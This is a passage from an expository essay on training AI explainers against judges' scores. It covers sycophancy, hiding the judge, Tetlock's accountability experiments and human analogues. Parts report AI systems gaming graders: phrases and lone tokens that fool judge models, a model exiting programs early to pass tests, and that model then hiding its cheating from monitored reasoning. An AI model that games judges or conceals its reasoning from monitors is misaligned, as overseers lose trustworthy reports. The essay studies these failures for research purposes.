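| Debate | Recognise the better argument after hearing objections | Evenly matched debaters and evidence the judge can trust |
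| Prover-verifier games | Learn to distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones | Problems with known answers |
| Imitation | Distinguish human explanations from a machine's | People who can do the task and explain it well |

A developer with a poor judge would therefore do best to test listeners, if suitable questions exist. These questions are easy to get when the aim is to predict an AI system, because the system supplies the correct answers. They are much harder to get when the aim is to teach people something that nobody can yet verify. Debate is more attractive in that case because Kenton's training didn't use correct answers, but it depends on a judge who doesn't fall for the critic's tricks.

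A better judge would not solve the problem of faithfulness, because an opponent who reads only the explanation knows no more than the judge about how the explainer reached its answer. The repair by Ferreira and colleagues avoids this limitation by experimenting on the model itself. A debater could use the same experiment, as could an examiner deciding what to ask.

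## Whether hiding the judge from the explainer helps

Exams, debates and verifiers change how a developer scores explanations. A developer can also keep the scoring as it is and limit what the explainer knows about the judge. A student who knows which professor will mark an essay can write what that professor likes to hear. If the professor's name is hidden, the student has to write something most professors would accept, but loses information that might have helped them explain things at the right level.

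### What a developer can hide

A developer could keep the explainer from knowing the judge's identity (a nurse or a statistician), her views (that people avoid ice cream when it's cold), her criteria (whether she gives marks for length) or her scores. Only hiding the scores fully prevents the explainer from learning about the judge, because every score gives it some evidence about her, whatever else the developer hides. But a developer who hides the scores can't train the explainer on them.

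Suppose judges prefer the longer of two equally good explanations 53% of the time, as in the psychology experiments. A statistician would need about 2,200 comparisons to have a good chance of detecting this preference. Developers often collect many more, so a reward model can learn it. One judge's peculiar tastes are harder to detect. If each judge makes only 50 comparisons, the statistician would reliably detect only a taste that the judge's choices follow at least about 70% of the time. A developer who rotates judges and leaves their names out of the data can therefore hide individual tastes fairly well, but can do little to hide the tastes that judges share.

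### A model with many judges

The earlier score model, in which a score is the sum of informativeness and the effect of pleasing features, can be extended to show what hiding the judge gains and loses. The numbers are again only an illustration. Suppose the judge is also the listener, and her score for an explanation has four parts:

- *q*, general quality, which helps any listener
- *t*, fit, which helps this listener in particular, such as an example from her own job
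- *c*, shared bias, the effect of features that nearly all judges like
- *d*, individual bias, the effect of features that only this judge likes

The explanation's informativeness for her is *q* + *t*. Assume that the four parts are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The system writes 100 explanations and submits one. If it can predict the judge's score, it submits the explanation she will score highest. Her scores have a standard deviation of 2, so the submitted explanation scores 2.51 × 2, or 5.02, on average, and each of the four parts contributes about 1.25. If the system can predict only what judges in general like, it has to choose by *q* + *c*. Those two parts then total 3.55 on average, or 1.77 each, and *t* and *d* average zero.

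| What the system knows | Judge's score | Informativeness (*q* + *t*) | Shared bias | Individual bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This judge | 5.02 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Judges in general | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0 |

Hiding the judge from the explainer removes individual bias, but the listener loses more than she gains because the explanation no longer fits her. It also makes the exploitation of shared bias worse, because selection can no longer act on *t* and *d* and so acts more strongly on *q* and *c*.

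Sometimes every listener needs the same information, so there is nothing to fit. In that case *t* drops out of the model, and hiding the judge raises *q* from 1.45 to 1.77. More generally, let *T* be the variance of fit and *D* the variance of individual bias, and keep the other two variances at 1. Hiding the judge then helps only if *D* exceeds 3*T* + 2*T*². When *T* is 0.1, a *D* of 0.33 is enough, but when *T* is 1, *D* has to exceed 5. So a developer has a better case for hiding the judge from a system that checks facts than from one that tutors children.

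A developer may be able to avoid this trade-off, because the listener and the judge can be different people. The system could be told that it is writing for a nurse who knows no statistics, but told nothing about the judges, who would rate how useful the explanation would be to her. If those judges could assess fit perfectly, the system would select on *q* + *t* + *c*, and informativeness would rise to 2.90, higher than in either row of the table. Real judges would presumably make mistakes about what a nurse finds useful, so 2.90 is a best case.

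### Experiments on accountability

Psychologists have compared known and unknown judges since the 1980s in research on *accountability*, here meaning the expectation of having to justify one's views to somebody. Philip Tetlock did much of this work. Psych Safety's *Accountability* reports that in one of his 1983 studies, people who expected to justify themselves to a liberal or a conservative shifted their stated positions towards that person's. People who didn't know the other person's views kept their positions but thought in more complex ways, apparently trying to anticipate objections. Tetlock calls this *preemptive self-criticism*.

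Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, made the same comparison with 325 people and four political issues, including capital punishment and university tuition. They promised one group complete confidentiality. They told everyone else to expect a recorded conversation in which they would have to justify their opinions to another participant. The researchers described this other participant as consistently liberal or consistently conservative, or gave no description. Some people wrote down their private thoughts before stating their positions, and others afterwards.

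Coders scored the thoughts for *integrative complexity*, from 1 to 7. A text with only one point of view gets a 1, one that recognises two gets a 3, and one that also connects them gets a 5 or more. Positions also run from 1 to 7, with higher numbers more liberal.

| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, position first | Position, thoughts first | Position, position first |
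|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Among people who wrote their thoughts first, those expecting a liberal audience took more liberal positions and those expecting a conservative audience took more conservative ones. An unknown audience barely moved people's positions but raised average complexity by 0.49 points to 2.05. Judging by the published test statistic, the increase is about 0.9 standard deviations, a large effect for psychology. The average was still well below 3, the score coders gave for recognising two points of view.

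People who had already stated a position reacted in the opposite way. They thought less complexly when they had to justify themselves, even to an unknown audience (scoring 1.39, compared with 1.64 when they answered to nobody), and mostly looked for reasons why they were right. This makes the earlier result harder to apply to AI systems, because many choose an answer first and explain it afterwards. If models resembled people in this respect, hiding the judge would not make their explanations more critical of answers they had already chosen. In Tetlock's study of a murder trial, accountability likewise helped only people who knew about it before they saw the evidence.

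The shifts towards the audience also disappeared when people stated their positions before they had time to think, even though they already knew whom they would meet. Tetlock and colleagues had expected people to shift automatically, but concluded that participants had used the thinking time to imagine their partner's point of view and had partly adopted it. If an AI system did the same, hiding the judge only while it wrote the final text would be too late.

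An audience known to disagree may have some of the same effect as an unknown one. Most participants were liberal. When they expected a conservative audience, 74% of their thoughts were on the more common side, about the same as for an unknown audience (75%) and lower than for a liberal one (82%). But their thoughts were less complex than those of people facing an unknown audience.

### Does more self-criticism mean more accuracy?

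The political issues had no right answers, so the experiment can't show whether self-critical people were more accurate. *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) describes earlier studies that are more informative. In a legal task, people who expected to justify their verdict remembered more of the evidence and didn't give too much weight to what they heard first. In another study, people who expected to justify their predictions predicted others' answers to a personality test more accurately and with more realistic confidence.

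Tetlock and Boettger's own experiment shows how the extra effort can make predictions worse. Students predicted the grades of a man called Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some of them also read irrelevant facts, such as that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month. Irrelevant facts usually make people's predictions less extreme. This *dilution effect* was stronger in students who expected to justify their predictions. They considered more information but were no better at telling which was useful. The experiment had only 10 people in each condition, though it used two prediction tasks.

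An explainer that prepares for every possible judge could include everything that any judge might want. Irrelevant details and extra length already raise satisfaction, so hiding the judge could make padding worse. Complexity would also be a poor thing to reward. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that coders rate a president's rhetoric as more complex when it is full of qualifiers such as "however" and "although". A model could learn to add those words without considering any objections.

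In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research and concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder, and that harder thinking doesn't always help. People are most likely to be open-minded and self-critical if they learn before forming an opinion that they will answer to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, interested in both accuracy and how people reach their conclusions, and entitled to ask. Not knowing the audience's views is only one of these conditions, and paid raters with three minutes per answer don't meet some of the others.

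Later evidence is mixed. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* covers 266 experiments from 1970 to 2016 and reports many desirable effects of accountability on decisions. In *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*, accountability for either the process or the outcome had no significant effect on people's moral judgments. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy with real agency staff. Accountability sometimes led them to stress information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most objectively accurate information. Professionals usually know what their clients and bosses want, so their situation is closer to explaining to a judge whose views they know.

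The drawback of hiding the listener also appears in work on intelligence agencies. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, warn that rewarding analysts for satisfying policymakers may lead them to support politicians' flawed views of the world. But analysts insulated from politicians may neglect urgent and legitimate questions, and if they answered only to one another, they might start to write only for one another. In the score model's terms, the agency would have removed individual bias but lost fit.

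None of the people in Tetlock's political experiment received repeated feedback. A participant who talked to a thousand anonymous students at the same university, and got a score after each conversation, would surely learn that liberal arguments scored well there. The experiments therefore show what happens when an explainer doesn't know the audience's views, whereas an explainer trained on scores gradually learns them.

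### Hiding the criteria

The prosecutor example from *Bayesian Persuasion* shows how keeping the judge's standard secret can help. When the prosecutor knew the standard, a lenient judge, who convicts when guilt is at least 50% likely, got 70 of 100 verdicts right, and a strict judge, who requires 90%, got about 97. Suppose he must instead design his investigation without knowing which judge he faces. Designing it for the lenient standard produces 60 convictions if the judge is lenient but none if the judge is strict, while designing it for the strict standard produces 33 with either judge.

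If the two standards are equally likely, he averages 30 convictions with the lenient design and 33 with the strict one, so he chooses the strict one. Hiding the standard then helps a lenient judge, who decides 97 cases correctly instead of 70. But if more than about 56% of judges are lenient, he designs the investigation for them. Hiding the standard then hurts a strict judge, who acquits everybody and gets only 70 cases right instead of the 97 she would have got if he had known her standard.

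Secrecy can also mislead honest people who are trying to meet the standard. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) analyse people who adjust their features to get a favourable decision, such as a loan, without knowing the lender's rule. They define the *price of opacity* as the lender's error rate with a secret rule minus its error rate with a public one. They also give a condition under which this price is positive, so the lender should publish the rule.

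Suppose a bank wants to lend to everyone whose honest credit score is at least 600, and anyone can add up to 50 points with cosmetic changes. If the bank publishes a threshold of 650, exactly the people it wants to lend to can reach it. If the threshold is secret, somebody with an honest score of 610 may guess that it is 630, raise their score only that far and miss out on the loan. Similarly, an explainer that hasn't been told the judge wants evidence might leave out good evidence.

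People may still game public criteria when they can meet them without doing what the criteria are meant to encourage. Tetlock and Mellers cite the food company H. J. Heinz, which paid division managers bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. The managers produced steady growth by changing when they shipped goods and by paying for services in advance, at a cost to the company. But Heinz could hardly have kept the target secret, because a bonus can't encourage managers to meet a target they don't know about.

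A reasonable compromise is to publish the standard but conceal which parts of the work the judge will check, as tax authorities do with audits. In the earlier example of a twenty-step argument with one false step, a judge who checks five steps at random finds the false one a quarter of the time. If the explainer knew which five she would check, it could put the false step elsewhere and she would never find it. During training, concealment keeps working only if she chooses new steps each time.

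### When an AI system knows the user's opinion

Researchers have tested more directly how a judge's views affect AI systems, by adding the user's opinion to a question or leaving it out. A tendency to agree with whatever the user thinks is called *sycophancy*. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) began questions about politics, philosophy and AI research with short biographies of invented users that made each user's views easy to guess. On the philosophy and research questions, the largest models' answers matched the user's view more than 90% of the time.

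Models without any RLHF behaved similarly, so training for approval can't be the only cause. People often talk to others who agree with them, and a model trained to continue human text may reproduce that agreement. RLHF did not remove the behavior.

Questions with a known answer give a clearer measure of the harm. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user suggested a wrong answer, even though the user claimed to be unsure. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, found that models rejected obviously wrong sums when they saw no opinion, but often accepted them when the user endorsed them. These models are several generations old, so the figures are poor estimates for current systems. The results still show that a model that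 can answer correctly may give a different answer after being told what the user believes.

Sharma and colleagues also found that, in a large set of human comparisons between answers, agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People also preferred truthful answers, so the two preferences could conflict when the user was wrong.

For a factual question, then, withholding the user's opinion looks like a good idea. This case matches the version of the score model without *t*, where hiding the judge helps. But users reveal their opinions in many ways. Somebody who asks why cold weather puts Bob off ice cream has already given the system a theory to agree with. A second model could rewrite the question as "Why did Bob refuse ice cream today?", though it might also remove information the system needs, such as the fact that the user has watched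 Bob refuse on ten cold days in a row.

Wei and colleagues left the user's opinion visible and trained models on simple examples in which that opinion had no connection with whether a claim was true, so training did not reward agreeing with the user. The models became less sycophantic on other questions too. This seems more practical than hiding opinions, because the model can still use what it knows about the user to choose a suitable example, but it requires training questions with known answers.

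### Do tricks that work on one judge work on others?

Hiding the judge's identity protects against a trick only if the trick works on few judges. Wen's model misled human evaluators who had taken no part in its training, which suggests that it had learned a trick that works on most readers.

Tests on model judges are more precise, because researchers can search for a trick that works on one model and then try it on another. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, searched for short phrases that, when added to any text, raise the score a small judge model gives it. The phrases also raised the scores given by larger judge models not used in the search. They worked much better when a judge scored texts one at a time than when it compared two.

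Some tricks fool a judge without any search for that judge's particular weaknesses. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that judge models from several developers sometimes accepted an answer that consisted only of a colon, or of an opening such as "Thought process:". They noticed this after a training run in which the model had stopped solving problems and produced only such openings. Someone who trains a system against one of these judges therefore can't rely on secretly switching to another to catch the problem.

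These results support the score model's prediction that shared bias persists, and gets worse, when the judge is hidden from the system. Model judges may share more biases than people do, since developers train them on much of the same text and sometimes on one another's outputs. As an example of a weakness people share, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes a system that learns to put policy arguments in coded racial language to make them more convincing. Replacing one judge with another who responds to the same language would not fix this.

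### Keeping the reasoning away from the judge

A developer can also do the reverse and hide part of the explainer's work from the judge. If the judge sees only a model's answer and not the reasoning it wrote first, she can't directly reward the reasoning for looking good.

OpenAI gave this reason in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced its first reasoning model, o1. The company hoped to monitor the model's reasoning for signs of trouble, such as plans to manipulate the user. It argued that monitoring would work only if the model could express its thoughts unaltered, and that the company therefore could not train the reasoning to comply with its policies or suit users' preferences. OpenAI also showed users a summary instead of the raw reasoning, partly for competitive reasons.

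The main evidence for this policy is the experiment mentioned earlier from Baker and colleagues' *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained a model on programming tasks, and it learned to cheat, for instance by making a program exit before the tests could fail. A weaker model that read the reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for one that saw only the actions. When the researchers penalised the model for reasoning that revealed cheating, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. Baker and colleagues recommend that developers avoid strong pressure on the reasoning, even if this makes a model somewhat less capable or less well behaved.

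This is a strong argument for hiding the reasoning during training, but hiding it doesn't make it faithful. Without a judge, the model gains nothing by tidying up its reasoning or by reporting its reasons completely. Before the researchers applied any selection in the Math Book test, Llama was already using the solutions without mentioning them.

Penalizing a model's answers can also make its reasoning less revealing. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, found this effect when they trained models with penalties that applied only to the final output. They describe two causes. First, the same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so when it learns to leave something out of the answer, it can also start leaving it out of the reasoning. Second, innocent-looking reasoning tends to lead to innocent-looking answers, so training that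 rewards those answers also reinforces the reasoning that came before them. They also tested changes to the training that reduce both effects.

Users still need an explanation they can read, and somebody has to judge that explanation. Developers can use the hidden reasoning to test whether it is faithful. If a model's reasoning mentions copying a solution and its explanation to the user describes a calculation, a developer can see that the explanation is unfaithful. But if the developer penalises every mismatch, the model can avoid the penalty either by being honest in the explanation or by leaving the copying out of its reasoning. It is safer to use the comparison only to measure how often explanations are unfaithful, and to keep the result out of the reward.

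## How explanations between people compare

Teachers, expert witnesses and financial advisers also explain things to people who reward them for seeming clear. If their satisfying explanations often mislead listeners too, finding the same problem in an AI system is weak evidence about how its developers trained it. These professions also have ways of limiting the problem, some of which may not work for AI systems.

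### Expert witnesses

Jurors usually can't check an expert's science, but they have to decide how much weight to give it. Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025), in *The Message or the Messenger*, ran three experiments in which 464, 651 and 738 people acted as jurors online. Everyone read about a student's murder, based on a real case from the 1980s. They also read a transcript in which an expert, questioned by lawyers for both sides, testified that DNA on the victim's car door came from the defendant, a patrol officer. Participants then gave a verdict and rated, from 1 to 7, how satisfying they found the explanation of the DNA.

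In all three studies, people who were more satisfied with the explanation were more likely to convict. With each extra point of satisfaction, the odds of a guilty verdict were 1.88, 1.53 and 1.44 times as high, respectively. The expert's credentials mattered much less. Participants thought experts with a PhD knew more than those with only a bachelor's degree, but the degree had no significant effect on verdicts in any study. Whether the expert had personally handled the evidence made a difference in the first study but not in the second.

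Satisfaction may not have caused the verdicts, though. Participants chose a verdict before they rated the explanation, and someone who has just voted to convict has a reason to think well of the evidence against the defendant.

The third study tested causation with two versions of the testimony. Both contained the same evidence and conclusion, in almost the same number of words, but in one the expert was less confident and said "like" throughout. The clearer version raised satisfaction from 5.67 to 6.06 and made the expert seem more knowledgeable, but it had no detectable overall effect on verdicts. Gittings and colleagues did find an indirect effect through how knowledgeable the expert seemed. People who thought the expert was more knowledgeable convicted more often, though that link is still only a correlation.

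The study was probably too small to show whether satisfaction affects conviction. If each point of satisfaction multiplies the odds of conviction by 1.44, a rise of 0.39 points would multiply them by only about 1.15. With 738 people, the odds would have to be multiplied by at least about 1.33 for the effect to be statistically significant.

These experiments also can't show how often satisfied jurors are wrong, because the DNA evidence was equally good in every version. The clearer testimony may have helped people understand the evidence, but nobody tested this. Directly measuring the gap between what satisfies jurors and what is accurate would require some experts to present flawed science. Gittings and colleagues cite earlier research in which both jurors and judges struggled to tell flawed science from sound science.

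### What students feel they have learned

Courses have exams, so researchers can compare students' impressions with what they learned. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of teaching the same physics to 149 Harvard students. In the lecture, an experienced instructor solved each problem while students copied the solution onto a handout. In the active class, students first tried the problem in small groups, then the instructor gave them the same solution. Every student had one class of each kind, on different topics, and the two instructors swapped methods between topics. After each class, students rated how much they had learned and took a 12-question test, written by someone who had not seen the teaching materials.

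Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active class than after the lecture, but rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. If both measures are normally distributed, a random student from the active class would outscore a random student from the lecture about 63% of the time, but would report having learned more about 35% of the time. A university that chose between these methods by asking students would therefore choose the lecture, even though students learned less from it.

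Differences of this size between two equal groups would by themselves produce a correlation of only about −0.06 between how much individual students felt they had learned and their scores. That is too weak to conclude that students who feel they have learned more have generally learned less. Students who already knew more physics were also better at judging how much they had learned.

The lecture probably felt more instructive because it was smoother. In interviews, 15 of 17 students said the active class seemed disjointed by comparison, and 14 mentioned frustration or confusion. Students who thought the instructor taught effectively felt they had learned about half a standard deviation more. Once Deslauriers and colleagues accounted for students' opinions of the instructor's effectiveness, the type of class no longer predicted how much students felt they had learned.

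Both groups heard the same explanation and differed only in whether they had struggled with the problem first. Training a tutoring system on satisfaction would therefore favor giving the solution immediately. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty argued that explanations that support learning may not be satisfying, but they lacked this kind of evidence.

Other students' reactions vary. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group work felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. But in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomized trial that also gave each student both kinds of class, medical students felt they had learned more from the active sessions. The paper suggests that people with a degree and a year of medical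 school may be better at judging their own learning. Teachers can also warn students about the illusion. At the start of another course, an instructor spent 20 minutes explaining why active classes feel less effective than they are, and 75% of students later said this had made them more favourable to the method.

### Ratings of professors and later grades

A test at the end of a class doesn't show whether students can use the material a year later. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, measured this using data on 10,534 students at the United States Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random. Everyone who takes introductory calculus has the same syllabus and exams, and the professors mark the exams jointly, so a lenient professor can't raise his own students' grades. Students must then take more advanced courses that build on calculus.

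When students rated a calculus professor as more effective, that professor's students tended to do better in calculus (a rank correlation of 0.36) but worse in later courses (−0.31). The professor whose students did worst in later courses ranked sixth in student ratings and seventh in calculus results. Students of more experienced professors tended to get lower grades in calculus but higher grades afterwards.

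Carrell and West speculate that one possible reason is that less experienced professors teach more closely to the exam, which all the professors see in advance, while experienced ones cover more and give students a deeper understanding. If so, the less experienced professors are teaching to the test, which can also spoil exams as a test of AI explainers.

But the harm was small. Having a calculus professor one standard deviation better than average at preparing students for later courses raised students' results in those courses by only 0.05 standard deviations. Choosing a professor with ratings one standard deviation higher would therefore lower a student's later results by only about 0.015 standard deviations. It is also uncertain whether professors who are good at teaching calculus are worse at preparing students for later courses. The two rankings have a correlation of −0.68, but the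 underlying model implies a correlation of only about −0.15, which could be due to chance. In an earlier version of the paper, Carrell and West looked at all subjects and found only that student ratings predicted later results poorly.

### The Dr Fox lecture

The best-known study of empty but satisfying teaching is much weaker evidence. In 1973, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly had an actor, introduced as Dr Fox, lecture on game theory and the education of doctors. Knight (1977) explains in *The Dr. Fox Effect* that they wanted to find out whether an impressive lecturer could satisfy experienced students that they had learned something from "irrelevant, conflicting and meaningless content". The three audiences had 55 members in total, according to *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture*, a forum post about the recording. They gave the lecture very favourable ratings.

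No audience heard a lecture with real content, so we don't know how much higher its ratings would have been. Peer and Babad later showed the original video to new audiences and claimed in the title of *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* to have ruled out "educational seduction". Education Week (2014) reports that people in the new study could enjoy the lecture without believing that they had learned anything. A developer who asks raters whether they liked an explanation may therefore get very different answers from one who asks what it taught them.

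An entertaining style can also help people learn. In *The Dr. Fox effect*, Ware and Williams showed 207 students one of six lectures, which varied in how much they covered and how seductive the delivery was. Students scored higher on a 26-question test after lectures with more content and after those with more seductive delivery. Ratings only partly matched these scores. Charm can apparently make an explanation both more satisfying and more informative, perhaps because people pay more attention to a lively speaker. Training a system to avoid all charm might therefore make its explanations less useful.

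### Forecasters and financial advisers

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran the accountability experiments, also spent almost two decades checking experts' predictions. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. They estimated the probability of future events, and Tetlock compared their estimates with what happened. Simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, often did at least as well as the experts.

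Tetlock found that experts who explained most events by one big idea made less accurate forecasts than those who combined many ideas and were readier to qualify their conclusions. The experts most in demand with the media also tended to be more overconfident than less prominent colleagues. Perhaps producers prefer guests who tell a simple story with confidence, or perhaps fame makes people overconfident. Either way, popularity with audiences was not a sign of accuracy. This is a plausible human example of the score model's harmful case, in which the features that please a judge are associated with lower quality.

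Financial advisers can earn trust by answering questions their clients can check. In *First Impressions Matter* (2018), Agnew, Bateman and colleagues asked people to choose between advisers who sometimes gave wrong advice. People were more likely to follow an adviser who gave good advice first and bad advice later than one who did the reverse. An adviser could exploit this by starting with an easy topic, where the client recognises the right answer, and then recommending a poor choice on a hard one. AI systems may gain trust in the same way without any plan to, because people often test a new system with questions they can already answer.

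### What keeps the gap small between people

Reputation protects listeners when they find out reasonably soon who was right. People know by tomorrow evening whether today's weather forecast was correct, but they rarely check what a commentator predicted five years ago. Calculus students rate their professor before they take the courses that would show how well he prepared them.

Cross-examination can expose a mistake while the listener is still deciding. In the jury experiments, both sides questioned the expert in every version of the testimony, so the results don't show how much cross-examination helped. The debate experiments are stronger evidence, because judges did better when an opponent could answer the expert. An opponent helps most when she knows as much as the expert, which is why lawyers often hire an expert of their own.

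Shared interests also help, as the theory of cheap talk predicts. Financial advisers' interests can differ from their clients', and for *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent them people posing as clients with different investments. The advisers often encouraged mistakes that earned them money, such as chasing funds with high recent returns. They also recommended funds with higher fees to clients who already had a low-fee, well-diversified portfolio. An adviser who wanted only approval would presumably have praised that portfolio, so a commercial motive can lead advisers to mislead clients even while contradicting them.

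Finally, listeners assess whether to believe what they are told. In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue that speakers often gain by misleading others, so people would not benefit from communication if they believed everything they heard. People must therefore have ways of filtering out false information, such as considering whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning, and whether the message fits what they already believe. Mock jurors did something similar when they considered the expert's degree and whether he had handled the evidence himself.

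Both checks have weaknesses. Someone who judges a message by her own beliefs will accept a false explanation that agrees with them, as with Bob and the cold weather. Someone who judges the speaker may rely on signs such as hesitation or a lack of detail, which often show that a person doesn't know the subject. A language model can write fluently and in detail about almost anything, so those signs are probably less useful for judging its explanations.

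### AI systems against skilled human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment comparing AI systems with unusually persuasive people. Participants discussed British policy questions in writing with either an AI system or a human persuader, and did not know which. The researchers measured how much participants' opinions changed, using the same 100-point scale as in Hackenburg's earlier political experiment, and compared this with the change in a control group that had chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

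The debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a £1,000 prize.

| Persuader | Number of people | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers, chosen at random | 132 | 4.7 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
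| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI systems | | About 12.9 |

The AI systems were more persuasive than the debaters mainly because they wrote more. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the systems to human speed and length, the systems were no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The restriction cut the number of factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. It also lowered listeners' ratings of how much they had learned by about 12 points out of 100.

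The results suggest that listeners are not very vigilant against false claims. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. Their feeling of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with false claims as with true ones. The total number of claims predicted a group's persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. The analysis also included human persuaders, so this weakness is not specific to AI systems.

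People may be more vigilant in ordinary life than in this experiment. Participants talked to a stranger with no reputation, nobody argued the other side, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Software checked the claims, and its mistakes would have weakened any correlation. The study therefore shows that vigilance alone does little, at least in a short conversation, but it doesn't show that vigilance is useless when combined with other protections.

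### What persuasion does not show about explanation

Persuading someone is different from giving them a satisfying or informative explanation. The researchers measured how opinions changed on questions such as what the government should do, most of which have no agreed answer. Someone whose agreement rises by 13 points may have learned relevant facts or accepted several false claims. Like the earlier experiment, this one did not test what listeners knew afterwards. The researchers also told the persuaders which side to argue.

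When a system explains its own answer, the explanation can be faithful or unfaithful, but that distinction doesn't apply to someone arguing an assigned side. The AI systems were following instructions to persuade by providing information, so we can't tell from the results what a system learns when developers reward it for satisfying explanations.

Persuasive ability can also help people reach the truth. Hackenburg and colleagues cite one study in which conversations with an AI system led to a lasting drop in belief in conspiracy theories, and another in which language models convinced people of such theories. They also cite a 2026 study by Luettgau and colleagues. According to its title, conversational AI increases political knowledge "as effectively as self-directed internet search". In the persuasion study itself, some models made more accurate claims on average than the human persuaders,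 and others made far less accurate ones.

Most of the persuasion had worn off when the researchers contacted listeners again in September 2026, typically about ten months after the conversation. Among those who replied, the effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4. Nobody knows whether an accurate explanation from the same systems would last longer. The comparison would be useful because one good reason to explain something is to give people an understanding they can still use months later.

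### How AI explainers differ from human ones

AI systems can go through much stronger selection than people. To find the tournament winners, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four rounds over three weeks with 1,154 people. The winners moved opinions by 2.5 points more than people chosen at random, although they also had more practice and better pay. In the group's earlier political experiment, choosing the best of several AI replies (best-of-n selection) added nearly as much, 2.3 points. A developer can repeat that selection for every reply, then train the system on the winning replies. A university can also select popular lecturers, but the process takes years and is limited to people who apply.

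AI systems also get far more feedback than people do. Training scores a very large number of an AI system's outputs, and the resulting changes carry over to every copy. Many professors get student ratings once a term, and an expert witness may learn only the verdict. The coached debaters got feedback closer to that of RLHF, since they could see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener and what the AI system would have said at any point. After eight hours of this, they used 54% more factual claims but became only 1.0 point more persuasive (confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). People may be fairly safe from skilled explainers partly because even skilled explainers are slow to learn what works.

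The number of listeners differs even more. A professor in Carrell and West's data taught about 140 students, in seven classes of 20, while the typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations in their career. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. A system that held only 100 million conversations a week would reach 10,000 in about a minute. If a thousand teachers misunderstand a topic, they will probably make different mistakes, which their students can discover by comparing what they were taught. Students who all ask the same system may get the same mistake and take their agreement as confirmation. But with so many listeners, someone is more likely to notice the mistake, and the developer can then correct it for everyone.

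People and AI systems also face different penalties for being caught. A witness who lies can go to prison, and a lawyer can use her old testimony against her at a later trial. Suppose a false claim gains an explainer 1 unit if nobody notices it, and listeners notice 5% of the time. If the witness loses 100 units when caught, she loses about 4 units per false claim on average and has a strong reason to be honest. If an AI system in training loses only 1 unit when caught, it gains 0.9 units per false claim on average and will learn to make such claims. Developers could impose much larger penalties, but a judge who mistook a true claim for a false one would then do more damage, because the system would learn to avoid true claims that look suspicious.

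Developers have reputations, and users can leave a company whose system misleads them. But a company's reputation depends on millions of conversations, so it discourages any one false claim much less than the threat of disgrace discourages a witness.

Like AI systems, people often give inaccurate accounts of their own reasons, but people's accounts are much harder to check. Nobody can have a doctor diagnose the same patient again with one symptom removed and no memory of the first diagnosis, but researchers can run this kind of test on a model. Ferreira and colleagues did so and found that Llama used solutions it didn't mention.

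### Christiano's test with human experts

Christiano thought that researchers could study lay judges before AI systems were capable enough to test. His setup needs a few experts, a difficult question and a judge who doesn't understand the experts' subject. For example, the judge might ask one physicist to predict the result of a new experiment, ask a second to argue against the prediction, and reward whoever is more persuasive. Researchers would then compare the judge's answer with the truth, or with what the experts would have said themselves.

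Christiano suggested trying this in sessions of two to eight hours. The same experts would face several judges and meet afterwards to work out better strategies, which would give them some of the practice that training gives an AI system. He expected that sincerely trying to win would matter more than how much the experts were paid. Even a good result would apply only to explainers who think somewhat like people. Christiano was more worried about AI systems that think in unfamiliar ways than about ones that are just much more capable than the judge.

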